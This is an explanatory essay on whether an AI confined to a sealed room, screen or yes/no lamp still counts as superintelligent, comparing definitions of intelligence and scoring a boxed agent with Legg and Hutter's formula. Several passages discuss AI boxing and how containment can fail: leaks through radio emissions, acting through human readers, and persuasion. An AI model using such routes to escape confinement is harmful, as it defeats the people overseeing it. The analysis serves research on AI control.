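# Can a Confined AI Be Superintelligent? Intelligence, Ability and the Power to Act

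## What is a confined superintelligence, and why is the label disputed?

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), a superintelligence is a machine that would far outperform the best human experts in science, strategy, persuasion and most other mental work. Because such a machine might do enormous harm, some researchers have proposed confining it. It would have no internet access or robot arms, and perhaps only a single screen on which a person reads its answers. A confined superintelligence is one kept under such restrictions.

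A machine confined to a sealed room may be unable to send an email or boil an egg, so it seems a little odd to call it superintelligent. Whether the label fits depends on whether intelligence includes the practical ability to act or only the thinking that would guide action.

### Bostrom's definition

Most discussions start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, in *Superintelligence* (2014), as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The organiser of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online seminar on the book, quoted this definition and promised to clear up its vagueness later. Some of that vagueness matters here, so we will go through the definition phrase by phrase.

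Bostrom's definition begins with "any intellect", and the "any" is deliberate. A contributor to the EA Forum, a discussion site, explains that a superintelligence could be a machine or a genetically engineered living being. It might surpass people through speed, many minds working together, or better thinking. The word "intellect" is also narrower than "agent" or "being", because it refers to a thinker without specifying what the thinker can get done.

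"Greatly exceeds" implies a large margin. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a machine that beats all humans most of the time only "weakly superhuman". A superintelligence has to beat everyone by a significant margin, except where the task has a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, two competent players always draw, so no intellect can do better than play perfectly. But the entry adds that in a real game it strongly wanted to win, a superintelligence might sabotage the opponent. The margin therefore depends partly on how much of the world a system can act on, and a confined system can act on little of it.

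In the phrase "cognitive performance", "cognitive" limits the comparison to mental work, which includes planning a bridge but not weightlifting. The definition leaves unclear whether "performance" means the score a system would get if tested or what the system actually does. These are much the same for a student in an exam, but they differ for a machine that cannot communicate with anyone.

Bostrom's other wordings compare a superintelligence with the best individual humans. A 1997 version, preserved on the AI Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* page, describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains". Wilks (2019), in a public lecture at Gresham College, discussed another that refers to the "best current human minds". Arbital's entry sets a higher standard, under which a superintelligence's estimates should also hold up against those of every human group.

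Finally, the phrase "virtually all domains of interest" excludes specialists. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because chess is only one domain. This breadth also makes a sealed machine hard to classify, because the 1997 version of the definition lists "social skills" alongside scientific creativity and general wisdom. It is not obvious what social skill amounts to in something that never meets anybody. Wilks complained that Bostrom's book contains no philosophical analysis of the concept of superintelligence and reads more like science fiction. That is harsh, but the one-sentence definition does not settle whether a sealed machine could qualify.

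### The vocabulary of confinement

Confinement means restricting a system's surroundings and connections to limit what it can affect or learn, while leaving the system itself unchanged. A surgeon stuck in a lift is confined in this sense. She cannot reach a patient or a telephone, but she herself is unchanged.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses the word differently. There, "confinement" covers measures built into an AI system that stop it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. "Containment" is the broader term, which also includes measures elsewhere in the world, such as enforcement. The paper's example of confinement is a metal box that blocks the machine's radio emissions. Most people would call that a change to the surroundings, so the two usages of "confinement" overlap more than the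 definitions suggest.

An airgap is a physical separation between a computer and every outside network. A family laptop that never goes online and gets its files from a memory stick has one. Information can still cross an airgap, as it does on the memory stick. In a mailing-list thread about security rules, Josefowitz (2022) replied to a colleague's several draft definitions of the term (*Definition of "Air Gapped"*). One draft allowed no electrical or wireless connection, so that data could cross only with human intervention and a transfer device. Another added "or wirelessly" to existing glossary wording. Both allow a person to carry data across by hand. TechTarget, a technology publisher, also lists "logical" air gaps, which separate systems on one network by means such as encryption and access rules. The term excludes those here because they are not physical separations.

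A confined system's output channel is whatever it can send out. A hospital patient who can only blink, once for yes and twice for no, has a much narrower channel than one who can talk, though their mind may be perfectly clear.

Affordances are the actions that a system's situation makes available to it. A phone's owner can do dozens of things with it when it has charge and a signal, but almost nothing when the battery is flat. An AI's important affordances come from access to tools, accounts, a network and a human reader.

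Most of the dispute is about the remaining two, ability and opportunity. An ability is what a system could do given the means and the occasion, which together make up an opportunity. A Finn in a village where nobody else speaks Finnish has the ability to hold a conversation in Finnish but no opportunity. A tourist in Helsinki with a phrasebook has the opportunity but lacks the ability.

### A machine in a sealed room

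Suppose, for example, that an AI system runs on computers in a sealed room with no cable or radio link to the outside. Before closing the door, examiners gave it every written test that anyone has devised, in mathematics, law, medicine, military planning and even the drafting of tactful letters, and it beat the best human candidates by a wide margin on all of them. Establishing such a result would be a separate difficulty, so this example assumes that the scores are sound.

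The following versions of the system differ only in what it can send out. In the first, it can print text on one screen, which a person reads. It can give that person a proof, a drug design or a persuasive lie, but it can affect the world only through the reader.

In the second version, the screen is off and the system can only answer yes or no by lighting a lamp. This limits it less than one might expect, because each answer can halve the possibilities. Twenty answers can pick out one item from 1,048,576. A questioner could even get prose from the system by asking whether the next letter falls in the first half of the alphabet, and so on. At five questions a character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 15,000 questions, or about ten days without sleep at one question a minute. Mainly, the system loses the chance to raise a subject that nobody has asked about.

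In the third version, questions may still go in and the processors still run, but no output comes back. This version is an idealisation because it stipulates that the room does not leak. John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's chapter on control for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that a computer could generate radio waves just by moving electrons around inside its processors. Blocking them might take a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops radio signals. Bostrom thinks perfect isolation is virtually impossible because any dealings with a human being compromise it.

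The program and hardware are the same in all three versions. Is the system a superintelligence in all three, in some, or in none?

### The locked door and the idle mind

One answer is that it is a superintelligence throughout. The argument is short:

1. Locking a door takes away opportunities and leaves the intellect behind the door as it was.
2. Sealing the room does nothing to the system except lock a door.
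3. Before the sealing, the system's intellect greatly exceeded the human one.
4. So it still does.

Much of the literature is written as though this were right. Everitt and colleagues, in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), observe that essentially any type of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities across the whole human range) can be turned into a system that only answers questions if people constrain its interaction with the real world. On that view, the constraint is external to the system. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) applies the word "super-intelligence" to a future computer that can interact with the world only by sending and receiving messages, without defending the choice. According to Arbital's entry, too, a superintelligence could not use its "available resources and options" to bring about every outcome one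 can describe. If a system with limited options can be called superintelligent, perhaps one with very few can be as well.

The opposing argument starts from what intelligence is for:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. A system that can achieve no goals does not have that ability.
3. The system with no output can achieve no goals.
4. So it has no intelligence, and certainly no superintelligence.

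Versions of the first premise are common among AI researchers, and the premise fits the reason people care about intelligence. Bostrom (2009), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth to ingenuity rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. One may wonder what would be left to admire in ingenuity without everything it brings about.

The third version of the machine, which has a screen and a willing reader, can achieve a good deal. A defender of the argument would therefore have to say that it is less intelligent than an unconfined copy, rather than that it has no intelligence. That is a stranger claim, because it implies that somebody outside can change how intelligent the machine is by flipping a switch.

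The argument from goals depends on what "can" means. If it means "can from where it stands, today", the second premise is trivially true, but the same reading implies that the Finn in the village cannot speak Finnish. If it means "could, given the chance", the third premise looks false, since the silent machine could achieve plenty if someone gave it back its screen. The argument needs a single sense of "can" on which both premises hold. Whether such a sense exists is a question about abilities in general, which philosophers have studied without computers in mind.

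The locked-door argument also has a weakness, because its second premise holds only if a restriction is like a door, and some restrictions are not.

### Doors, slots and lobotomies

People can restrict a system's surroundings by removing its network connection, robot arms and bank account. They can restrict its output channel, as the lamp does. Or they can change the system itself by deleting some of what it knows, training it to refuse certain requests or running it on worse hardware. The first two are confinement, and the third is a built-in limit. The locked-door argument doesn't apply to built-in limits, because the changed system is no longer the one the examiners tested.

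Bostrom distinguishes boxing from stunting. Danaher's IEET summary models an AI as a sensor that takes in information, a processor that works on it, and an actuator (anything from a screen to a robot arm) that responds. Boxing restricts the sensor and actuator. It may be physical, with a container and a few permitted actuators, or informational, with limits on the data going in and out. In the extreme case, the system can only answer yes or no on a teletype. Stunting mainly limits the processor, through slow hardware, less memory or a narrow range of data.

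Both methods have drawbacks. The organiser of the same reading group noted in *Superintelligence 13*, the instalment on these methods, that a boxed system must still interact with somebody to be useful. A system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little may overcome the handicap. A heavily stunted system is not a superintelligence because it is not intelligent enough. The label is harder to settle for a boxed system, which may be intelligent enough but is restricted in how it can act.

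Limits on a system's data are hard to classify because, as Danaher rightly notes, this kind of stunting overlaps with informational boxing. Bostrom considers a system that may process only facts about, say, peptide chemistry, and doubts that this would hold back a strong intellect for long, since it might infer a great deal from a little. A useful test is whether the restriction changes the system itself. If engineers withhold biology during training, the system never learns biology, whereas if they stop sending news to a finished system, its information goes out of date but the system is otherwise unchanged.

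In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction when they list ways to make AI less dangerous. They write that narrowing a system's knowledge to one field reduces its cognitive ability, whereas narrowing the scope of its actions reduces its potential impact. They also separate understanding from agency, which they define as "the ability to change the world to achieve goals". This is nearly the first premise of the argument from goals, except that the premise is about intelligence.

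The best-known design for a restricted superintelligence is the oracle, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The machine with the screen is an oracle, and so is the machine with the lamp, though it gives only very short answers. The silent machine is not an oracle because it answers nothing. An oracle need not be highly intelligent. Sarma and Hay, in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), count ordinary computer algebra systems, which manipulate equations, as oracles of limited capability.

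A system might only answer questions because it has no other way to act, or because it has no other aim. Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) describes the second kind, a system whose final goal is to give correct answers and which would usually be boxed as well. If released, it might keep answering questions, whereas a system with other aims that answered only because it was confined might stop.

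### What turns on the label

The dispute is partly about a word, but people draw conclusions from that word. If intelligence requires present power to achieve goals, then "superintelligence" describes a machine together with its situation, and a technician could create or abolish one by moving a plug. If a system can remain superintelligent under any amount of confinement, the public learns very little from the label about what the system can do to them. *Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of the online seminar, includes a related complaint by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that more intelligence need not bring more power.

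The ambiguity also affects safety claims. A company that announces a safely contained superintelligence is claiming that the system is superintelligent and that it is not dangerous. *Thinking inside the box* gives reasons to distrust the second claim, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites it for the point that isolating an oracle offers little guarantee if the system's aims conflict with those of its users. A company that says its sealed machine is not a superintelligence may be making no safety claim, since it may only be using a definition that excludes confined systems.

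A law that bans superintelligence or requires a licence for it would eventually have to settle whether the label covers confined systems. If the law counts a system's abilities, a laboratory cannot avoid it by disconnecting the system from the network, but inspectors must measure abilities that the system may have no way to show. If the law counts only what the system can do in its current situation, inspection is easier, but a laboratory may lawfully build any system it likes as long as it keeps the system confined.

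## Do established definitions of intelligence require the ability to act?

The argument that a sealed machine has no intelligence rests on the premise that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Some of the best-known definitions support that premise, but others are only about thinking, and one that an AI company uses is about paid work. Whether a sealed machine counts as intelligent therefore depends partly on the definition.

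Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, showed how much the choice of definition can matter. The paper sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, for example scoring well on tasks, replacing paid labour or learning new skills efficiently. Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against each kind of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, failed under those based on learning efficiency, and could not be judged under the economic ones without evidence about jobs. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another scorer might get somewhat different results. The sorting is still a good idea, and for a confined system it is useful to ask what part action plays in each definition.

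### Definitions that measure thinking

The idea of a superintelligence goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This standard concerns intellectual activities. The machine in the sealed room proves theorems and plans campaigns whether it has a screen, a lamp or no output at all, so it is ultraintelligent in all three versions. A few intellectual activities, such as teaching or cross-examining a witness, need a second person, and the machine with no output has the skill for these but cannot do them.

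Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion" requires more than his definition of an ultraintelligent machine does. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The silent machine can produce such designs, but they never leave the room, so no explosion follows unless the machine can rewrite its own program.

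*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines human-level AI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. It says an AGI can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, each worth 10 points out of 100. It leaves out motor skills and touch because it measures the mind, not the quality of the "actuators or sensors" attached to it. Confinement takes away actuators and sensors, so on this principle it should not lower the machine's score.

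In practice, some of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests do depend on actuators. Natural-sounding speech is worth 3 points, and moving a mouse or other pointer quickly and accurately is worth 1. A machine tested after being confined to a text-only screen would lose those 4 points. Because an AGI needs all 100, even a machine that outperformed every living mathematician would fall short if it lacked a loudspeaker and a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues presumably don't want that result, and the obvious remedy is to test the machine before confining it.

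They also argue that a chatbot that looks everything up online may be compensating for an unreliable memory, which they call a "capability contortion". If they are right, disconnecting a machine from the network may lower its scores on some tasks without making it any less intelligent.

Their paper does include action in its list of other kinds of AI that matter for strategy. "Pandemic AI" can "engineer and produce" dangerous pathogens, "Self-Sustaining AI" can acquire resources and defend its own existence, and "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. The list also includes superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words, which don't mention action. The machine with the screen might therefore be a superintelligence without being a Pandemic AI, because it can work out how to make a pathogen but has no laboratory.

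### Definitions that measure goals achieved

The psychologist David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, included action in his definition of intelligence. *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (1944) calls it the global capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally and to deal effectively with his environment". Because this defines intelligence as a capacity, the silent machine doesn't necessarily fail it. Psychologists give Wechsler's tests at a desk and take the scores as evidence of how somebody would cope elsewhere. They don't assume that people lose the capacity to deal with the world while confined to the testing room.

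In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed more than seventy definitions they had collected into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, like that this definition doesn't tie intelligence to human likeness or to having a body, but object that it ignores the conditions in which the intelligence would have to operate. For a confined system, the whole difficulty lies in those conditions.

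The phrase "a wide range of environments" does help, though, because a sealed room is only one environment. On this reading, if the machine would do brilliantly in a thousand others, its failure to achieve anything in this one should barely affect the total. Similarly, a swimmer does not lose the ability to swim by being in a desert. Legg and Hutter's mathematical version is harder to apply, because one has to decide whether the box is part of the agent or part of the environment.

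The definition hardest for a confined machine to meet comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines are intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". The natural way to work out what a machine's actions can be expected to achieve is to look at its situation, and a machine that can only light a lamp can be expected to achieve rather little.

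How much a confined machine can achieve depends on its objective. Suppose that two copies of the machine have exactly the same knowledge and reasoning, but one's only objective is to give correct answers and the other's is to build a city on Mars. Behind the lamp, the first copy achieves its objective every time somebody asks a question, while the second makes no progress. Taken literally, Russell's definition makes the first copy far more intelligent than the second, though both would give the same answers in an exam. Even the silent machine might count as intelligent if its only objective were to find out whether some conjecture is true, since it could do that without telling anyone. These results are strange for a measure of intellect, but less strange for a measure of how successful a machine is, which may be closer to what Russell needed in a book about machines that pursue the wrong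 objectives.

One way to keep goals in the definition without counting confinement against the machine is to compare it with people who have the same options. Arbital's entry on superintelligence does this using policies, the rules by which agents choose their next action from what they have observed so far. If a person can think of a policy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it is following, the agent is probably not a superintelligence. The lamp machine can pass this test, because a human expert locked in the same room with the same lamp would do no better. But the silent machine passes too easily, as would a brick, because no policy achieves anything outside the room and so no person can suggest a better one.

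### Definitions that measure work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A confined machine has difficulty meeting both the "highly autonomous" and the "work" conditions. The machine with the screen can draft a contract, but somebody has to read it, print it and get it signed. The machine isn't autonomous in any ordinary sense, and a good deal of valuable work consists of steps it can't do, such as the signing.

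Other tests in this family measure intellect even less directly. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes for a given job if it does the job and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call a system "transformative AI" once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Fletcher and Khan also report, from leaked documents, that Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. A sealed machine cannot apply for a job, and whether it could earn $100 billion depends on how well the owner sells its output. A less intelligent machine with a better sales team might therefore reach that figure sooner.

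Definitions of this kind are useful for some purposes. An economist who wants to know when wages will fall should care about the work a system does and very little about how intelligent it is in confinement. Fletcher and Khan add that a company's choice of definition leads outsiders to measure some things rather than others. They contrast OpenAI's "economically valuable work" with Google's "most cognitive tasks". The machine with the screen has a much better claim under Google's wording.

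### Capability and autonomy on separate scales

Several groups use separate scales for what a system can do and what it does unsupervised. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. One of its principles is to focus on potential, not deployment. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, a system meets the definition if it is shown to perform the tasks at the required level, even if it is never used in the real world.

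*Levels of AGI* does not require deployment because that would bring in legal and social hurdles, as well as ethical and safety concerns, that have nothing to do with the technology. If deployment were required, a system that a laboratory kept locked up out of caution could not count as AGI. *Levels of AGI* also treats the ability to perform physical tasks as adding to a system's generality, but not as a prerequisite. All three versions of the machine qualify under these rules, provided that somebody saw it pass the tests before it was sealed. A machine that had never had an output could not meet that condition, since nobody could have watched it demonstrate anything.

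Autonomy has its own scale, based on the AI's role in relation to its user, from tool to independent agent. Higher levels become possible as capability grows, but nobody has to use them, and a person may sensibly want a very capable system to act only as a tool.

Feng and colleagues go further in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and they treat it as a design decision that need not follow capability closely. To show this, they imagine five versions of an agent with the same model, tools, environment and request. Only the user's role changes, from directing every step to merely watching. The five versions have the same abilities but very different degrees of independence.

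*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same separation for companies that deploy agents. Its "Allowed Autonomy Level" is the autonomy an organisation authorises an agent to exercise, regardless of what the agent is technically capable of, and it should not exceed what the organisation is willing to answer for. The five levels run from "hands on", where a person stays in control throughout, to "mind off". A manager who moves an agent from one level to another changes its permissions without making it any more or less intelligent.

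Confinement is not quite the same as low autonomy. An agent with a network connection and strict orders to ask before each step has low autonomy but could do many things. The lamp machine might choose what to think about all day without anyone's approval and still have only a lamp. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel allow for this by grading an agent's "efficacy", its ability to affect its environment, separately from its autonomy. Confinement lowers efficacy directly. Their autonomy scale, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports it, runs from systems that can do a single automated task to systems that can do every task without oversight. Because the scale depends on how many tasks a system can do, it still measures a good deal of capability along with autonomy.

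Bengio and colleagues split agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Their example of high intelligence with no affordances is a person fully paralysed by locked-in syndrome. They think an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they worry about, so taking away any one would remove most of the risk of losing control.

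On this account, the three versions of the machine are equally intelligent and differ only in affordances. The version with a screen has some because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, even an AI restricted to an isolated computer can act through the people who operate it. The version with a lamp has fewer, and the silent machine has none. An agent with no affordances is not much of an agent, so one can say that the silent machine has lost its agency but kept its intelligence. This is a neat answer to the argument from goals, in which intelligence and agency are the same thing.

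The parts are not fully independent, however. Bengio and colleagues note that skills such as persuasion and hacking open up a richer set of actions. If a dull chatbot and a superhuman persuader communicate through identical screens, the persuader has more affordances because it can get the reader to do more. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that high cognitive ability can in theory exist without agency. They add that a question-answering system, or oracle, in continuing contact with the world is already an agent, whose available actions consist of text. Restricting the output channel reduces this agency, but only closing the channel eliminates it.

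### A bar made of ten thousand experts

Genewein and colleagues also set one of the most demanding standards for artificial superintelligence (ASI) so far. Legg and Hutter both worked on the report, which uses their idea of performance across many environments as background. It defines an ASI as a system that exceeds "large human-expert collectives" on "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity". As an example, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and let it solve the problem.

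Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of labour, and the machine has about one year to do better. In that year, the lamp machine could deliver about 2,100 pages by answering one yes-or-no question a second, which is enough for a very long proof. It would fail badly on small jobs. A person can type a two-page memo in an hour, but the lamp machine would need more than eight. The thinking might take a second, and the rest of the time would be spent signalling with the lamp.

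The phrase "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity" could include physical work, but it is better read as covering only cognitive tasks. The report defines AGI by "cognitive" tasks and omits that word when it defines ASI. Read literally, the ASI definition covers bricklaying and midwifery, so no system without a body would qualify, confined or not. However, the report's opening summary describes an ASI as "more intelligent and cognitively capable" than large organisations of people, and it puts progress in robotics outside its scope.

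Even that reading leaves a problem for a sealed machine, because a lot of intellectual work requires physical action. The imagined experts have the laboratories of 2010. A laboratory doesn't help them prove a theorem, but it lets them test candidate drugs, which the machine can't do. Genewein and colleagues themselves note that an AI may invent hypotheses at digital speed and still have to wait for chemical reactions and growing cells. The machine with the screen can meet the standard in experimental science only if its reader runs the experiments and types in the results.

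The report considers and rejects another definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to the result. A confined machine would do very badly by that standard, because adding even one person who could handle objects and make phone calls would make an enormous difference. The rejected definition therefore depends much more on the machine's surroundings.

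### Prediction and the profit from it

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, tries to cover both thought and action by defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Chen objects that some earlier definitions require only that someone has an ability, whether or not they can show it, while others are based only on results, regardless of how they were reached.

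The part about benefit, which Chen calls "gainability", combines the ability to come up with possible actions and the ability to judge how good a state of affairs is. Chen argues that prediction alone cannot be enough, because weather-forecasting systems predict well and most people would not call them intelligent. This is not a strong argument, since these systems also handle only weather, and that narrowness would explain the reaction just as well.

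In Chen's more useful olive example, two people both foresee a good harvest. One cuts back on olive oil and waits for the price to fall, while the other reserves the olive presses cheaply and rents them out at a profit when everyone needs one. Their predictions are equally accurate, but Chen counts the second person as more intelligent. If the silent machine made the same forecast and immediately thought of reserving the presses, it still could not contact their owner. It would earn nothing from the presses, just like the first person, even though it had the idea that person lacked.

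Some passages in Chen's definition separate the two, but the test Chen proposes would not. Chen requires actual benefits that follow from actions, and the silent machine produces none. Chen also describes possible actions as those an agent perceives as achievable given its own abilities and its environment, so confinement leaves the machine with fewer of them. But the proposed test is a simulated world in which people and machines get the same information and the same means of acting. To test a laundry robot, for example, the examiners would control the weather and check how wet the clothes are at the end. Such a test would give the silent machine the means of acting that it lacks, and the machine would pass easily.

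### Two meanings of "can"

The table applies each definition to the three versions of the machine, assuming that its exam results from before it was sealed are valid. For definitions of AGI, "yes" means that the machine qualifies as AGI. "Given the chance" means that the machine meets the definition if "can" means "could, with the means and opportunity", but not if it means "can in its current situation".

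| Definition | Role of action | With the screen | With the lamp | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None beyond thinking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Only a way to take the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wechsler | Part of the capacity | Yes | Given the chance | Given the chance |
| Legg and Hutter, informal version | The means to goals | Yes | Given the chance | Given the chance |
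| Russell | The thing measured | Depends on its objectives | Depends on its objectives | Only if its objectives concern its own thinking |
| OpenAI | Unsupervised work | Given the chance | Given the chance | Given the chance |
| Morris and colleagues | One demonstration is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues, intelligence only | Counted separately, as affordances | Yes | Yes | Yes |
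| Genewein and colleagues | Performing the tasks | Yes, if the reader runs experiments | Given the chance | Given the chance |
| Chen | Needed to benefit from predictions | Yes | Given the chance | Given the chance |

Four of the ten definitions clearly count the silent machine as intelligent. For five of the other six, the answer depends on how we read the same word. Wechsler's and Hendrycks's definitions seem to differ on whether action is part of intelligence, but they classify every version of the machine the same way if "capacity" means what someone could do given the means and the opportunity. If it means what someone can do right now, Wechsler's definition excludes the silent machine, along with many people who are only temporarily unable to act.

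The generous reading needs a limit, because with enough retraining and better hardware almost any program could beat the experts and so count as intelligent. The chance a program is given must therefore leave the program as it is, and must not do the thinking for it. A weak chatbot with an internet connection could pass every exam by forwarding the questions to a stronger system, but the chatbot would not deserve the credit. The chance may include a screen, a reader, a laboratory and some time, as long as the same things would not make a weak system look brilliant. This line will sometimes be hard to draw, since a search engine, for example, does more than a telephone but less than a person who knows the answers.

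Even if "can" is read generously, two equally intelligent machines still rate differently under Russell's definition when one has a harder goal. "Highly autonomous" may also describe how a company has set up a system, in which case even a very capable system won't qualify until the company changes the setup. In both cases the definition measures something other than intellect, and a sealed machine can fall short of it however well it thinks.

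## How does a mathematical measure of intelligence score an agent in a box?

The informal definitions don't settle whether a box is part of the agent inside it or part of that agent's environment. The formula in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) requires a choice, because it has separate symbols for the agent and the environment. Legg and Hutter built it phrase by phrase from their own sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments.

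In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar won or missed is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

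### The formula, symbol by symbol

The Greek letter upsilon stands for the agent's score:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

π is the agent's policy. For every history of actions, observations and rewards that could occur, it gives the probability of each possible next action. The agent might be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard, and Legg and Hutter place no limits on how it works inside.

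μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history. The symbol Σ_μ means that the formula adds up results over all environments that meet two conditions. A computer must be able to calculate the probabilities, and the total reward must never exceed 1.

V_μ^π is the expected total reward of the policy π in the environment μ. Because the reward comes from the environment, each environment includes a goal. Chess with a reward for losing is therefore a different environment from ordinary chess.

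K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count much more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

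An agent must therefore do well in many environments to get a high score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a lot of reward in the environment that describes chess and very little elsewhere, so its score is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher.

The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but objects to using Occam's razor to set the weights. Legg and Hutter accept that measuring program length on a different reference computer can change how agents rank. Neither problem matters when one agent gets more reward than another in every environment, because no choice of weights can then reverse their order. A superintelligence that beats people in virtually all domains comes close to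 that case.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call Υ only asymptotically computable. Any practical test therefore has to approximate it, and Legg and Hutter suggest doing so by running the agent in a large sample of simulated environments.

### What happens when someone locks the door

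Locking an agent in a room changes its environment but not its policy, which still includes what it would do with a telephone or a laboratory. The formula adds up the reward the policy would get in every environment and has no term for the one the agent is actually in, so confinement does not change the score.

The sum also already includes sealed rooms. Legg and Hutter describe a complicated environment in which the reward is always maximal, so every policy is optimal, even one that does nothing. A sealed room is similar but gives a smaller reward. It adds the same amount to the score of a brilliant agent as to that of an agent acting at random. That amount may be substantial, because the measure gives more weight to simpler environments, and a rule such as "give the same reward whatever happens" takes a very short program to write.

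In a simplified version with three environments, a number puzzle has weight 1/2, and a card game and a negotiation have weight 1/4 each. An AI expects to earn 0.9 in the puzzle, 0.8 in the card game and 0.9 in the negotiation, so its score is 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.875. A human who expects to earn 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.3 + 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.525.

If both are in a sealed room where every action earns 0.1, each gets 0.1, and anyone judging by those results would call them equally intelligent. Their scores are still 0.875 and 0.525. If the room had replaced the card game as one of the three environments, the AI would have scored 0.7 and the human 0.425. The gap is narrower because both earn the same reward in the room, but the AI still leads, regardless of which of them is actually in there.

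Legg and Hutter use a story to separate intelligence from success. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or No?" In each of the first twelve rounds, saying yes wins the note. Any sensible player then says yes in the thirteenth, not knowing that this time it means getting shot. Someone who failed to see the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the more intelligent answer, because it was the best bet on the evidence. Likewise, a machine that earns a reward of 0.1 in a room where no agent could earn more has not shown any lack of intelligence.

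They concede that an agent with no objective, or no desire to affect its environment, might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but write that its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". This is a fair description of the silent machine, but the formula doesn't lower an agent's score because other people can't detect or use its intelligence.

Time complicates this a little, because a policy's next action depends on its history, and a machine that has spent a year in a room has a year of uneventful history. Genewein and colleagues point out that the score suits a learning algorithm over its whole life, so one should compare a trained system with an ideal agent that has had the same training data. What a machine fails to learn in isolation is therefore separate from its policy's score.

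### Yes or no, everywhere

A restriction that applies to the AI in every environment is more serious than a locked room. Suppose the AI can answer only yes or no, whatever the task. The table gives its expected rewards and those of a human under the same limit.

| | Number puzzle (weight 1/2) | Card game (weight 1/4) | Negotiation (weight 1/4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unrestricted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
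| Human, unrestricted | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.525 |
| AI, yes or no only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
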